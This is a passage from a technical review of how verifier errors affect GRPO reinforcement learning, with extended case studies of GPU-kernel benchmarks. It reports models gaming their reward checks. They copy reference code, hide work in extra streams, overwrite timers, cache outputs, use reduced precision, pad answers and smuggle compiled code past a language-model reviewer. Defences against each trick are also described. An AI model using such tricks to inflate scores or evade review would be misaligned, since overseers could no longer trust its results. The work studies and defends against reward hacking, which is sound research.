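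Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained with a continuous score from a reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate, as judged by another language model, from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. It made little difference in mathematics with accurate pass/fail rewards.

Removing the division, however, did little to restore variety. On a test that counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same prompt, the model averaged 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO, and 2.28 after GRPO without the division. When the researchers also rewarded answers for differing from the rest of the group, the average reached 3.35 with the division and 5.49 without it. The division explains only a small part of the loss of variety, but it made the reward for differing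 much less effective.

*RAGEN-2* gives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's update. For a group of $K$ outputs, the expected squared error is at least

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{var(noise)}}{\text{var(reward)}}\cdot E\|s\|^2$$

where $s$ is the direction in the model's weights that makes an output more likely. Wang, Gui and colleagues describe this bound as growing in inverse proportion to the variance of the reward. But that variance includes the noise, so the middle fraction can't exceed 1. It is the same noise share as before, and the bound is highest when the outputs differ only by noise.

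One remedy is to rank prompts by how much their rewards vary and train only on the high-variance ones. This improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. It is a reasonable defence against noise but not against exploits, because a prompt where one exploit far outscores the other responses also has high variance and would pass the filter.

Low-variance groups can do harm even without the division. The reward then has little influence on the update, while the KL penalty and similar terms stay at full strength. Wang, Gui and colleagues blame this imbalance for what they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning looks varied on any one task but is much the same from task to task. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle movements, describes a related problem with removing the division. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most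 0.5, so the division at least doubles every advantage. If a developer removes it without rescaling the advantages, the KL penalty may suppress learning.

Two other projects got better results from continuous scores without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, using scores that are highest on average when a forecaster reports its true probabilities. The division made the forecasts overconfident, and removing it significantly improved the probabilities, though the model's top choice was right about as often either way. This is good evidence because the forecasts were scored against real events. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that replacing the division with a fixed multiplier made the reward rise faster and peak higher. This is weaker evidence because some of the extra reward could come from errors in the score.

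Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found a case where the division helped. They trained models to recommend films, using Reddit requests that several people had answered. One version of the reward was the fraction of those people who had named a film. If 40 people replied and only one of the model's eight lists contained a film that any of them had named, that list got an advantage of 2.47 whether one person or all 40 had named the film. The division can therefore amplify a single person's vote up to 40-fold. By contrast, with pass/fail rewards and groups of eight, the scaling varies between groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

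One run with the fractional reward went badly wrong after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. But the fractional reward worked well in a different model, which was trained with a control on the length of its lists. Dividing by each group's standard deviation placed 22.5% of people's suggestions in the model's top 20, compared with 21.9% when dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation. Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the 40-fold amplification is a worst case rather than typical.

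The division also has some theoretical support. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that, under certain assumptions, it speeds up learning from pass/fail rewards by taking larger steps on prompts where larger steps are safe. In their mathematics experiments, it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no significant difference to a 7-billion-parameter one. The proof relies on the variance of pass/fail rewards being small only when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Continuous scores can also have a small variance because the verifier gives similar marks to everything, so the proof doesn't carry over to them directly.

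Similar scores are common in image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models gave nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt. As training continued, scores kept rising, but the images became unnaturally dark under one reward model and oversaturated under another. The researchers blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores, and they reduced the problem by scoring each image on how often it beat the others in pairwise comparisons. But they kept the division and changed the verifier, so the improvement doesn't show that the division was at fault.

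The case for dropping the division is fairly good when scores are continuous, noisy and close together, provided the developer rescales the advantages. Dropping it won't stop an exploit that scores far above the other responses, and will give that exploit more influence.

### When exploits are the only successes

In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters often avoided writing a kernel. It copied the PyTorch reference, or wrote an empty class that inherited the reference's code. Sometimes it put a broken kernel inside an error handler that ran the reference when the kernel failed. The output was correct because the reference had produced it, and a straight copy ran at the reference's speed and scored about 1.3.

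When the model couldn't write a working kernel, these copies were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and Baronio and colleagues think the normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. In their groups of 16, if one copy succeeds and 15 honest attempts fail, the copy's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87. If four of the honest attempts instead score 1.3, the same as the copy, all five get an advantage of 1.48.

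The team therefore switched to QwQ-32B, a more capable model that could write working kernels more often. The switch alone would not have removed the incentive to copy, because a copy would still have scored higher than the typical honest success. Before training, QwQ-32B produced a correct kernel in 11% of its tries on the test tasks, and its average speed was 0.08 times the reference's, counting failures as zero. Its correct kernels therefore ran at roughly 0.7 times the reference's speed on average, which earns a score of about 1.0.

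So the team also changed the verifier to give a score of 0 to any response that contained PyTorch's ready-made neural-network functions, an error handler, or the keyword for an empty class. The testing program also had a bug. It ran the reference just before the model's kernel, and the kernel could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the right answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result could therefore pass. The team fixed this by running the model's kernel first.

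QwQ-32B still found a partial shortcut. The harder tasks required several operations in sequence, which a good solution combines into one kernel. The model combined only simple ones, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the operation most worth optimising, often a convolution, to PyTorch. The Dr. Kernel paper, which describes another model for this kind of work, calls this lazy optimisation. The results were correct and the timings were real, so more accurate timing would not have helped. The team had to extend the ban to every PyTorch function that could do the work.

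The final model, Kevin, produced correct kernels for 82% of the test tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B before training. The final run combined the stronger model with all the new checks, so this result can't show how much each contributed. The bans work by matching text, so they reject some legitimate code and stop only the shortcuts the team had already seen.

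## What do different kinds of verifier error do to training?

Whether a policy can learn to trigger a verifier error affects training more than how often the error occurs. For example, a model can learn to copy a PyTorch reference, but random errors give it nothing to exploit. All but two of the experiments below use pass/fail rewards, and the other two use continuous scores.

### Random errors and the number J

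Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of good outputs and accepts 10% of bad ones, and chance alone decides which. On average a good output earns 0.8 and a bad one earns 0.1, a difference of 0.7. With a perfect verifier the difference would be 1. In general, a good output earns 1 minus the false-negative rate and a bad output earns the false-positive rate, so the difference is

$$J = 1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}$$

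GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which leaves the difference in average reward between good and bad outputs unchanged at $J$. Random errors therefore multiply the average push towards good outputs by $J$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$, so in a large group the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$.

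Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run. If $p$ is the share of bad outputs, their simplest model gives

$$\text{rate of change of } p \;\propto\; -\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive or squared, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

- If $J$ is above zero, bad outputs die out. Noise only slows this down, and a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.
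- If $J$ is zero, the reward has no average effect, and the policy drifts.
- If $J$ is below zero, bad outputs take over.

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program, then randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try.

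| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the theory throughout. The stronger prediction, that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training, is untested because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps. That prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the theory predicts that training settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so noise lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts.

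In the two rows with a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain why. For groups of eight and a model that is right 12.8% of the time, the average gap in advantage between good and bad outputs is 2.26 with a perfect verifier, 0.75 with only false negatives, and 0.60 with only false positives. If the model were right 87.2% of the time, the last two figures would swap, so false positives should be more harmful mainly while a model is still usually wrong.

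### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

This theory treats the verifier's errors as random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the question or the output. The policy cannot exploit some systematic errors. For example, if the answer key to one question is wrong, no general habit will earn the same undeserved reward on other questions. The policy can exploit other systematic errors, such as a checker's acceptance of any answer that contains a certain word.

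Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by training models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. A program can check these sums perfectly, so they could add errors to the training verifier and still track the true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four answers to each question, then tested each model on 500 new sums, with 16 tries at each.

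| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
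| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still well behind at the end of training. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo added repetitive words that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English, and both went on to improve at arithmetic.

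Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer and $J$ had fallen to about zero. With almost every answer earning the same reward, accuracy plateaued.

The two trigger words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Models trained with "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly did the sum properly. Models trained with "python" wrote what looked like Python code that was never run, and made up its output. For a sum whose answer was 79.637, one such response gave −33.054. Training rewarded these responses as highly as correct arithmetic, and the models' ability to do the sums collapsed.

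To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under an accurate verifier, of the starting model's outputs that contain the trigger. It is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than others. The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

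| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tended to appear with good arithmetic spread with it and led to plateaus. For phrases that tended to appear with bad arithmetic, starting frequency mattered most. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the trained model repeated the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it faded.

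A plausible explanation is that the trigger and correct arithmetic both earn full reward, so the outcome depends on which spreads first. A phrase in 12.8% of outputs appears in 42% of groups of four, while one in 5.9% of outputs appears in 22%. If correct arithmetic spreads first, most groups tie at full reward and the trigger gains little. The evidence for the pattern is fairly good but narrow, since it comes from one run per phrase on a single model, and every phrase started in 5% to 15% of outputs.

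Whether a verifier error ruins training can depend on the model. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a model that developers had already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote the word, and training went normally. The error's consistency also matters, since models didn't exploit it when the verifier accepted "python" only half the time. A verifier that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths usually only delayed training, because the models rarely learned to aim for the range unless it was close to the length they would have settled on anyway.

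The verifier's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance for near misses by accepting only those on one side of the right answer. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors, yet it led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

$J$ can be high just before a collapse. Suppose a model's honest attempts are right 20% of the time and 5% of its outputs use the "python" trigger, always with a wrong answer. The verifier accepts every correct output and only 6% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.94. But an output with the trigger earns 1 every time, while an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average. $J$ measures how well the verifier separates right outputs from wrong ones, but it doesn't account for how much easier it is for the model to learn to use the trigger than to answer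 correctly.

Exploitable errors can also be self-reinforcing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that, other things being equal, wrong outputs have more influence on the next update when they make up a larger share of the accepted outputs.

### Why the evidence seems contradictory

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training tolerates quite a lot of noise. They trained models to write short Python programs and scored each program by the share of the problem's three unit tests it passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of programs written for it. Without noise, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.890 late in training. It lost less than one percentage point with up to 20% of groups reversed, and about two points with 30%. With so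 few runs, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

Reversing the scores in a whole group turns each score $r$ into $1-r$, which changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its normal size and still has the right sign. The false-positive and false-negative rates are both 20%, so $J$ is also 0.6.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using only wrong answer keys, taken from the model's own mistakes. Earlier research with this data had reported results close to those of clean training, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed those, the model scored 9 percentage points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than after clean training, about the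 same as a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Across several benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

Real mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training questions that ask for a database query and found errors in 62% of the reference answers. Models trained on the original answers were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

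These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of error. When the noise changes from one attempt to the next, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. But when the answer key is wrong, every right answer to that question fails on every attempt, so the false-negative rate is 100% and $J$ can't be above zero. If the model often gives the same wrong answer as the key, $J$ is clearly negative. Yet if only 10% of the keys are wrong, the average $J$ over the whole dataset can still be well above zero.

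One of Zhu and Kang's results doesn't fit this account. When they used random integers as the answer keys, the model ended up 7 to 28 points worse than before training. Nearly every output fails under such a key, so $J$ is close to zero and the theory predicts no change. Dividing by the standard deviation may partly explain the drop, since it gives a very large advantage to a lone accidental match, as it does to a lone PyTorch copy.

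$J$ also doesn't measure how errors are spread within a group. Plesner and colleagues found that this matters with their continuous score. Reversing the results of whole groups 10% of the time left the final score at 0.883, compared with 0.884 for clean training. Reversing the results of individual programs at the same rate lowered it to 0.863, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.852, though these two figures rest on only two runs each. If all eight programs in a group are correct, reversing every result produces a harmless tie, but reversing one pushes the model strongly away from a correct program. When programs' results are reversed individually at a 10% rate, more than half of such groups contain at least one reversal.

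### Weak tests that did little harm

Persistent errors don't always damage a model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied flaws already present in a widely used set of Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass every time. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems with these tests as the pass/fail reward, and a second copy in the same way but with about 100 stricter tests per problem. Zhang fixed the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

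The weak tests inflated the training reward without doing measurable harm. After 400 steps, the reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the weak tests, while the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse on new problems. The 95% upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the maximum loss Zhang had set in advance as acceptable.

The model also did not learn to exploit the verifier's false positives. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. They appeared mostly on problems where the untrained model had already written wrong programs that passed, so checking 16 programs per problem before training predicted well where they would occur. About half of the rewarded false positives contained real bugs, and the rest reflected faults in the stricter tests or in how those tests ran. The share of false positives also did not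 grow in two other small models. These results are good evidence about small models and short runs, but they can't rule out exploitation by larger models or over longer training.

Part of the explanation may be that each weak test accepts different mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this idea with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems, such as 7 × 8. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false-positive rate fixed.

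At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, but the share averaged 16% when it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The problems use the same weights, so rewarding an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and each problem whose verifier rejects that answer makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

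With the shared answer, the final share of wrong answers ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and larger training steps made the exploit far more successful. "Certainly" works on every sum, so each success reinforces the same behavior, whereas a bug that the tests miss in one Python problem is usually useless on the next. Li, Pandey and Chen offer this mechanism as a hypothesis about larger models, and it fits the other findings well.

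### The pattern across 58 studies

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors published up to September 2026. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives lead to plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't reach cause gradual or limited losses. Some of the worst cases involved language-model judges that accepted empty or meaningless answers.

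The exceptions show that the kind of error isn't the only thing that matters. Lv and colleagues trained a Qwen model that reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, and random errors can lower the final result under those conditions.

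The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results each come from a single run.

The heavy use of Qwen is a particular problem because one of its mathematics models has probably seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Even random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Zhu and Kang used this model for their main mathematics experiments, though their database results don't depend on MATH-500. The broad difference between random and exploitable errors is well supported, but the size of any loss may not transfer to other models or tasks.

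### What carries over to continuous scores

$J$ has no direct counterpart for continuous scores. With a pass/fail reward, there are only two levels of quality, and the average reward rises by $J$ from the lower to the higher, so $J$ is the slope of a straight line. A continuous score has many levels, and the average score can follow any curve as the intended value rises. For example, a simulator might rank ordinary schedules correctly but overrate terrible ones that scatter related jobs across the cluster, and no single slope describes such a verifier.

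The simplest random error is noise that is independent of the output. With this noise, the average difference in score between two schedules still equals the difference in their value. But the noise increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so in a large group it shrinks the average advantages by the same proportion as it shrinks the gain from best-of-n selection.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure close to a general version of $J$, called selection error. It is the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two outputs higher, with ties counting as half. In the pass/fail case, comparing a random good output with a random bad one gives a selection error of $(1-J)/2$, so a verifier no better than chance has a selection error of 0.5 and a $J$ of zero. Unlike $J$, selection error also works for scores on a scale.

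Arunkumar and colleagues tested how different verifier errors affect training, using a task with an exact continuous score. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a program allowed or blocked an action by naming which of ten features determined the decision. The exact score penalized both missing and irrelevant features. The researchers trained the model with this score and with several faulty versions, and used the exact score to measure every result. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on new programs. Training with the exact score raised this to an average of 0.871.

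One faulty verifier checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision and ignored any irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. Its training score reached 0.940 while its exact score fell to 0.667. Another verifier checked only how many of the relevant features the model had named, and with it the training score reached 0.974 while the exact score fell to 0.692.

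The model trained with the second of these verifiers got slightly worse, because naming extra features is easy and the verifier never penalised it. The verifier's selection error was only 0.132 ($J$ = 0.74), and the theory would have predicted slower progress if the errors had been random. Random mistakes in reading which features the model had named only diluted what it learned. The harm from naming extra features recurred in all ten of the team's further comparisons, though its size varied and all the tests used the same narrow kind of task.

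The most useful question about a pass/fail verifier is whether the policy can reach its errors, and that question applies to continuous scores as well. But some of the reassuring pass/fail results may not carry over, because an exploit that can only tie with a correct answer under a pass/fail reward can beat it under a continuous score. If the reward in Zhang's experiment had also counted speed, a program that passed the weak tests by skipping some of the work could have outscored every correct program in its group.

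## What happens when a program measures speed or mathematical quality?

A GPU kernel that skips some of the required work can score higher than any kernel that does all of it. As in Kevin's training, the reward usually depends on how fast a correct kernel runs relative to a reference program, so results from this field apply directly to continuous scores, without extrapolating from pass/fail experiments. Models have fooled the verifier even though it is little more than a timer and a comparison of two outputs. They have found ways to falsify the timing, skip work and compute answers at lower precision than they should.

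### Hiding work from the clock

A graphics processor works through queues of operations called streams. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark in which models try to speed up 250 PyTorch programs, timed a kernel by putting one marker in the main stream before the kernel's operations and another after them. If a kernel puts its operations in a second stream, the processor can reach the closing marker before they finish, so the measured time is too short.

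In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these programs with speed as the reward. In their first version, 82 of the model's 250 kernels used extra streams to look faster than they were, and the overall measured speedup was 18 times. The researchers concluded that prompt instructions were not enough to stop this, so they made the timer wait for every stream. The final model's kernels averaged 3.12 times the reference's speed, with a median of 1.42. If the earlier figure of 18 is an average over all 250 kernels, and the 168 that didn't use this trick were about as fast as the final model's, the other 82 must have averaged nearly 50 times the reference's speed.

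Errors this large outweigh the real differences between kernels. Suppose the reference takes 10 milliseconds and a kernel takes 8, of which 7.5 run in a second stream. The timer measures only the other 0.5 milliseconds, so the speedup appears to be 20x instead of 1.25x. As with the schedules earlier, kernels in the same GRPO group that don't exploit the timer then get almost equal advantages, so the update hardly distinguishes the best of them from the worst.

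GitHub users found a second exploit in the CUDA-L1 kernels. For a matrix multiplication, the code returned an object that held the two matrices without multiplying them. The multiplication happened only when the verifier compared the output with the reference output, after the timer had stopped, so the result was correct but the measured time left out the multiplication. Li and colleagues now check, before the timer stops, that the output is an ordinary tensor (an array of numbers) with its own memory on the right device.

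A cruder method is to overwrite the timing function so that it returns a small number. Lin, Modi and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) saw this repeatedly in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernel problems drawn from 124 AI models. To produce strong solutions, they ran agents (language models that write, test and revise code in a loop) on every problem. They rejected 14.5% of submissions (589) for exploits.

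| What the exploit falsifies | Method | Submissions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Calculates with shorter numbers and converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Clock | Overwrites the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Clock | Hides work in another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Work | Returns a stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Clock or work | Rarer methods | 29 | 0.7% |

These counts include only the exploits that the checks caught, so the true rate could be higher. They also aren't comparable with the 33% in CUDA-L1, where training had reinforced a single loophole that nothing blocked. A missed exploit would have mattered a lot in NVIDIA's setup, because each new round of agents could build on any solution that had passed the checks. New exploits still turn up occasionally, so a person also reviews every solution that Lin and colleagues consider adopting as a new baseline.

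### Skipping the computation

A single timing is noisy, so a verifier runs the same kernel many times and averages the results. SOL-ExecBench times 50 runs in each of three trials. If the inputs sit at the same memory address on every run, a kernel can compute the answer once and return a stored copy on later runs.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, encountered this with agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights they did not train. One task was a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of a network. In early runs, reported speedups sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because the agents had added a cache that recognised inputs it had already processed. Without such caches, the final kernel was 93 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. A thousandfold speedup on this kernel is plainly suspicious, but a false gain of 10% would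 be much harder to notice. Nobody on the team read the kernels' code.

CUDA-L1's model also learned to cache results by memory address. The cached result is wrong when new inputs arrive at an old address, so the verifier should reject it. In a few cases the wrong result passed because the verifier allowed small differences from the correct output. The same model learned to shrink the problem, for example by reducing the number of inputs the kernel processed at a time.

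Some kernels in SOL-ExecBench computed correct results until they passed a correctness check, then stopped computing. One used CUDA's ability to record a sequence of operations and replay it, which avoids launching each operation separately. The kernel sent its real work to a stream that the recording didn't cover, so that work ran only once, during the recording, and filled the output with correct results. The timed replays contained no work. A programmer could easily do this by accident, and a search that keeps the fastest passing program would select the kernel whether or not the error was deliberate.

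### When lower precision is a fair optimisation

The largest category in NVIDIA's table is also the most disputed. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, and a common 16-bit format carries about three. The 16-bit numbers take up half as much memory, so there is less data to move, and they are often much faster to multiply. Engineers use them throughout AI systems because they usually change a neural network's output very little. A kernel that receives 32-bit numbers, calculates with 16-bit ones and converts the answer back may therefore be what a good engineer would write.

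Lin and colleagues accept part of this argument. They allow lower precision when the input and output types match the specification and the results stay within tight tolerances, because some problems don't need all 32 bits. The tolerance then determines whether such a kernel counts as an optimisation or an exploit. To set it for ordinary problems, they ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measured the absolute tolerance it needed, and added a 25% margin. A looser margin would have reclassified some of the 259 rejected kernels as legitimate. Reclassifying all of them would lower the share of exploits from 14.5% to about 8%.

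The case for treating lower precision as gaming is strongest when the tests cover a narrower range of inputs than the kernel will meet in use. That 16-bit format can't represent a number above 65,504, so a kernel could pass on random inputs of ordinary size and fail on larger ones. The same tolerance can also be too loose for some problems and too strict for others. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) accepts any output whose values are all within 0.001 of the reference's. If the correct values on some problem were all smaller than 0.001 in magnitude, a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. SOL-ExecBench prevents this by rejecting all-zero outputs unless the reference's are zero too.

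A strict correctness check can rule out faster programs. In work by Luo and colleagues, one kernel had to choose exactly the same 2,048 tokens as the reference. To reproduce the reference's scores bit for bit, the agents avoided the processor's fast matrix hardware and did the arithmetic with ordinary 32-bit operations. The kernel could probably have been faster if the operator had accepted an occasional difference in the last few tokens.

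A kernel that gains speed by giving a less precise result within the tolerance deserves its higher score if the operator would accept that result in use and the tolerance was set to reflect this. If the operator needs full precision and the tolerance is just too loose, the score gained from the extra speed is an error.

### Defences and what they cost

SOL-ExecBench's evaluation program blocks most of the exploits. It copies the inputs and shifts them by 256 bytes before each timed run, so a kernel can't recognise them by address. It counts running threads, confirms that the timing functions are still at their original place in memory, and accepts only ordinary tensors as output. Each submission runs in a separate process and must pass several correctness tests on random inputs. A language model also reads the code before it runs to look for subtler patterns, but some submissions carried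 compiled machine code disguised as text, which bypasses any review of the source.

The defences also hinder some honest work. The benchmark forbids extra streams, although they have legitimate uses. PyTorch's own compiler may rely on them, so a submission may be unable to reproduce the baseline it has to beat. Lin and colleagues consider the ban acceptable because kernels for large language models gain little from several streams. They also make every submission share PyTorch's memory manager, which tends to hold on to freed memory. This can disadvantage kernels written without PyTorch on problems that fill more than half of the processor's memory.

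CUDA-L1 makes the timer wait for all streams, which still allows their legitimate uses. But a complete ban is easier to enforce, because the timer has to cover every stream, and the recording exploit involved one that CUDA had created implicitly.

Careful measurement doesn't help much against exploits. Li and colleagues timed each kernel repeatedly for up to 30 minutes on an otherwise idle processor, alternating it with the reference in random order, and discarded inconsistent timings. If a speedup exceeded 3 times, or twice the previous record, they repeated the test on a second processor and required the results to agree within 10%. These steps protect well against random jitter, which they saw cause large false speedups. But a hidden stream would pass all these tests because it hides the same work on every processor.

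A runtime below the estimated physical minimum is another warning sign. Lin and colleagues count the arithmetic operations and the data to be moved in each problem, and from these estimate the shortest time a processor could take. Their benchmark scores a kernel by how much of the gap between a baseline and this limit it closes. A kernel that appears to beat the limit is audited. Some legitimate kernels could also trigger an audit, because the estimate depends only on the sizes of the inputs and ignores savings from, for example, repeated values. An exploit that makes a slow kernel appear faster, but not faster than the limit, does not trigger an audit.

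A huge speedup doesn't prove that something is wrong. The kernel that selects 2,048 tokens ended up 1,101 times as fast as its PyTorch reference, and Luo and colleagues present this as a real gain. In 69 of the 128 test cases, the text had 2,048 tokens or fewer, so the kernel had to select all of them and could skip scoring them. The reference scored them anyway. Skipping this step is a fair optimisation because it gives the right answer for every possible input. The size of the speedup is still largely due to a naive reference, since the kernel was about 21 times as fast as FlashInfer, an established kernel library. In a similar case from CUDA-L1, the reference used full matrix multiplication to multiply a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The model's kernel scaled each row of the second matrix instead and ran 64 times as fast.

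To prevent further caching, Luo and colleagues put a rule against it in every agent's prompt. They also required agents to report first-run and later-run speeds separately if a kernel relied on a legitimate cache. Relying on a prompt rule seems to conflict with the finding in CUDA-L1 that prompts weren't enough. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues were training their model, so every successful exploit made that exploit more common, while Luo and colleagues' model never changed. The speed of the mixture-of-experts kernel also has some outside support. Luo and colleagues measured it at almost twice FlashInfer's speed, and the organisers of a kernel-writing contest measured it at 1.71 times.

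### Kernels that do none of the work

Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for graphics processors. In all six shortcuts they identified, PyTorch does the real computation, as it did in the copies that Baronio and colleagues had to ban. The responses contain either code that only looks like a kernel or no kernel at all.

The reward explains the attraction. An incorrect response earned 0, and a correct one earned

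$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+s-1.8)}}$$

where $s$ is its speed relative to PyTorch's compiler. Before training, GPT-5's correct kernels averaged 0.73 times the compiler's speed, which is worth 0.48. A response that let PyTorch do everything at the compiler's speed would earn 0.55, with almost no risk of a wrong answer.

One defence searches the code for a kernel that the main program could reach. Another runs the code and records whether any Triton kernel starts. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this second check in its training environment. Based on how they work, each check should reject the shortcuts marked "no" in its column.

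| Shortcut | Can the program reach a kernel? | Does a kernel run? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls PyTorch's own operation | No | No |
| Defines a kernel but never calls it | No | No |
| Calls the kernel only in a branch that never runs | Yes | No |
| Runs the kernel and ignores its result | Yes | Yes |
| Runs a kernel that just copies PyTorch's result | Yes | Yes |
| Runs kernels that add zero or multiply by one | Yes | Yes |

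Running the code catches more than reading it, but neither check shows that the kernel did anything useful. To catch the remaining shortcuts, Tehrani and colleagues use a second copy of GPT-5 as a judge. They describe the known types in its prompt and ask it to flag new ones. After training, the share of problems with a correct kernel rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, while average speed rose only from 0.73 to 0.81 times the compiler's. The gain in correctness is real only to the extent that the judge recognised kernels of the last three kinds.

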